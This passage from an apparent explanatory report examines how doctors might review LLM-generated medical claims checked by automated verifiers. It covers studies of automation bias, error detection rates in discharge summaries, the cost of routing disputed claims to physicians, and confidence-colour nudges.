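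Less experienced readers may gain nothing from correct explanations to offset the harm from misleading ones. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 111 medical students. Misleading explanations lowered their accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, so asking how sure they felt would not have revealed that they had been misled.

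Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an August 2026 dermatology study in which experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong AI advice, but deferred to it more when they saw it first. A doctor reviewing a model's claims always sees the claim first, but the system can at least hide the verifier's verdict.

Doctors may still be better off with the models. The title of Chanda, Wies and colleagues' *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) states both effects. Doctors' average accuracy can rise because the model is usually right, even if they accept some errors they would have avoided alone.

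Finding errors in a finished document is also hard. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) reports a test with errors planted in simulated discharge summaries. Cancer specialists found 47.8% of the errors on average, while o4-mini-high found 87.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8%. The two models' rates are far higher than the verifiers' rates in the cardiology and MedExpert tests. Planted errors may be easier for a model to find, since a wrong laboratory value can contradict the rest of the record. Detection rates also don't count the correct statements that a model wrongly flags, and such false alarms were the cardiology verifier's main weakness.

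### Sending only disputed claims to a doctor

The cardiology team recommend running a second verifier and sending a doctor the accepted claims that it disputes, because those are wrong far more often than the rest. The same rule could apply to rejected claims. The second verifier disagreed with 223 of the 606 rejections, and 151 of those 223 claims were correct, including 29 that were right according to another source. A doctor who saw the disputed claims in time could stop the correct ones from going to the rewriter.

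The estimates below assume that a doctor needs two minutes per claim and costs $100 an hour, or about $3.33 per claim. The second verifier cost far less, at 0.7 cents per judgement. At the audit's rates, 100 answers would produce about 27 disputed acceptances and 12 disputed rejections.

| Check | Cost per answer |
|---|---|
| First verifier, including drafting and correction | 1.65 cents |
| Second verifier on every claim | about 5 cents |
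| Doctor on disputed claims | about $1.30 |
| Doctor on every claim | about $26 |

Even with this selection, the doctor accounts for nearly all of the cost. Waiting for the doctor also takes minutes or hours, which might be acceptable for a hospital's tumour board but not for a patient asking a chatbot.

A doctor who reviews only the disputed claims would miss most of the errors that the first verifier accepted, because only about a third of those errors are in disputed claims. If the doctor notices 47.8% of the errors in the disputed claims, as the specialists did with the discharge summaries, the review would catch about 15% of the errors the first verifier missed, while a perfect doctor would catch 32%. The real figure probably lies between the two, because judging one short claim beside its guideline passage is easier than searching a whole document for faults. The doctor also would not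 see the 134 correct claims that both verifiers rejected, so these would still go to the rewriter.

Doctors also disagree with one another. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, three human experts checked facts against summaries of prostate cancer research and agreed with a kappa of only 0.43. One doctor's judgment on a disputed claim is therefore weak evidence, but asking three doctors would triple the largest item in the table.

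The evidence for selecting which claims a doctor reviews concerns where errors are concentrated, while most of the evidence against relying on the doctor comes from tasks in which people could see a model's advice. The two are compatible and suggest sending disputed claims to a doctor without the verifiers' verdicts. The cardiology team withheld the verdicts in this way when their internist judged accepted claims. No trial described here compares withholding the verdicts on disputed claims with showing them.

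Another approach is to tell doctors how reliable the model is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a Lahore University of Management Sciences trial that began in January 2026, with 50 planned participants. It tests whether physicians are less likely to accept ChatGPT-5.1's errors when they see its baseline accuracy and a colour-coded rating of its confidence in each case. A claim checker could supply such colours, but in the cardiology audit about half of the red marks would have been wrong.

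A hospital choosing a system needs to know how often the verifier accepts false claims and rejects true ones, and what share of corrections do harm, all measured on questions like the hospital's own. Giving those figures to individual doctors may not be enough. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024) gave physicians a statistical model's predictions for 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, along with information about the model's quality. The physicians rated the model as more reliable after reading this information, but most could not describe how its developers had validated it.
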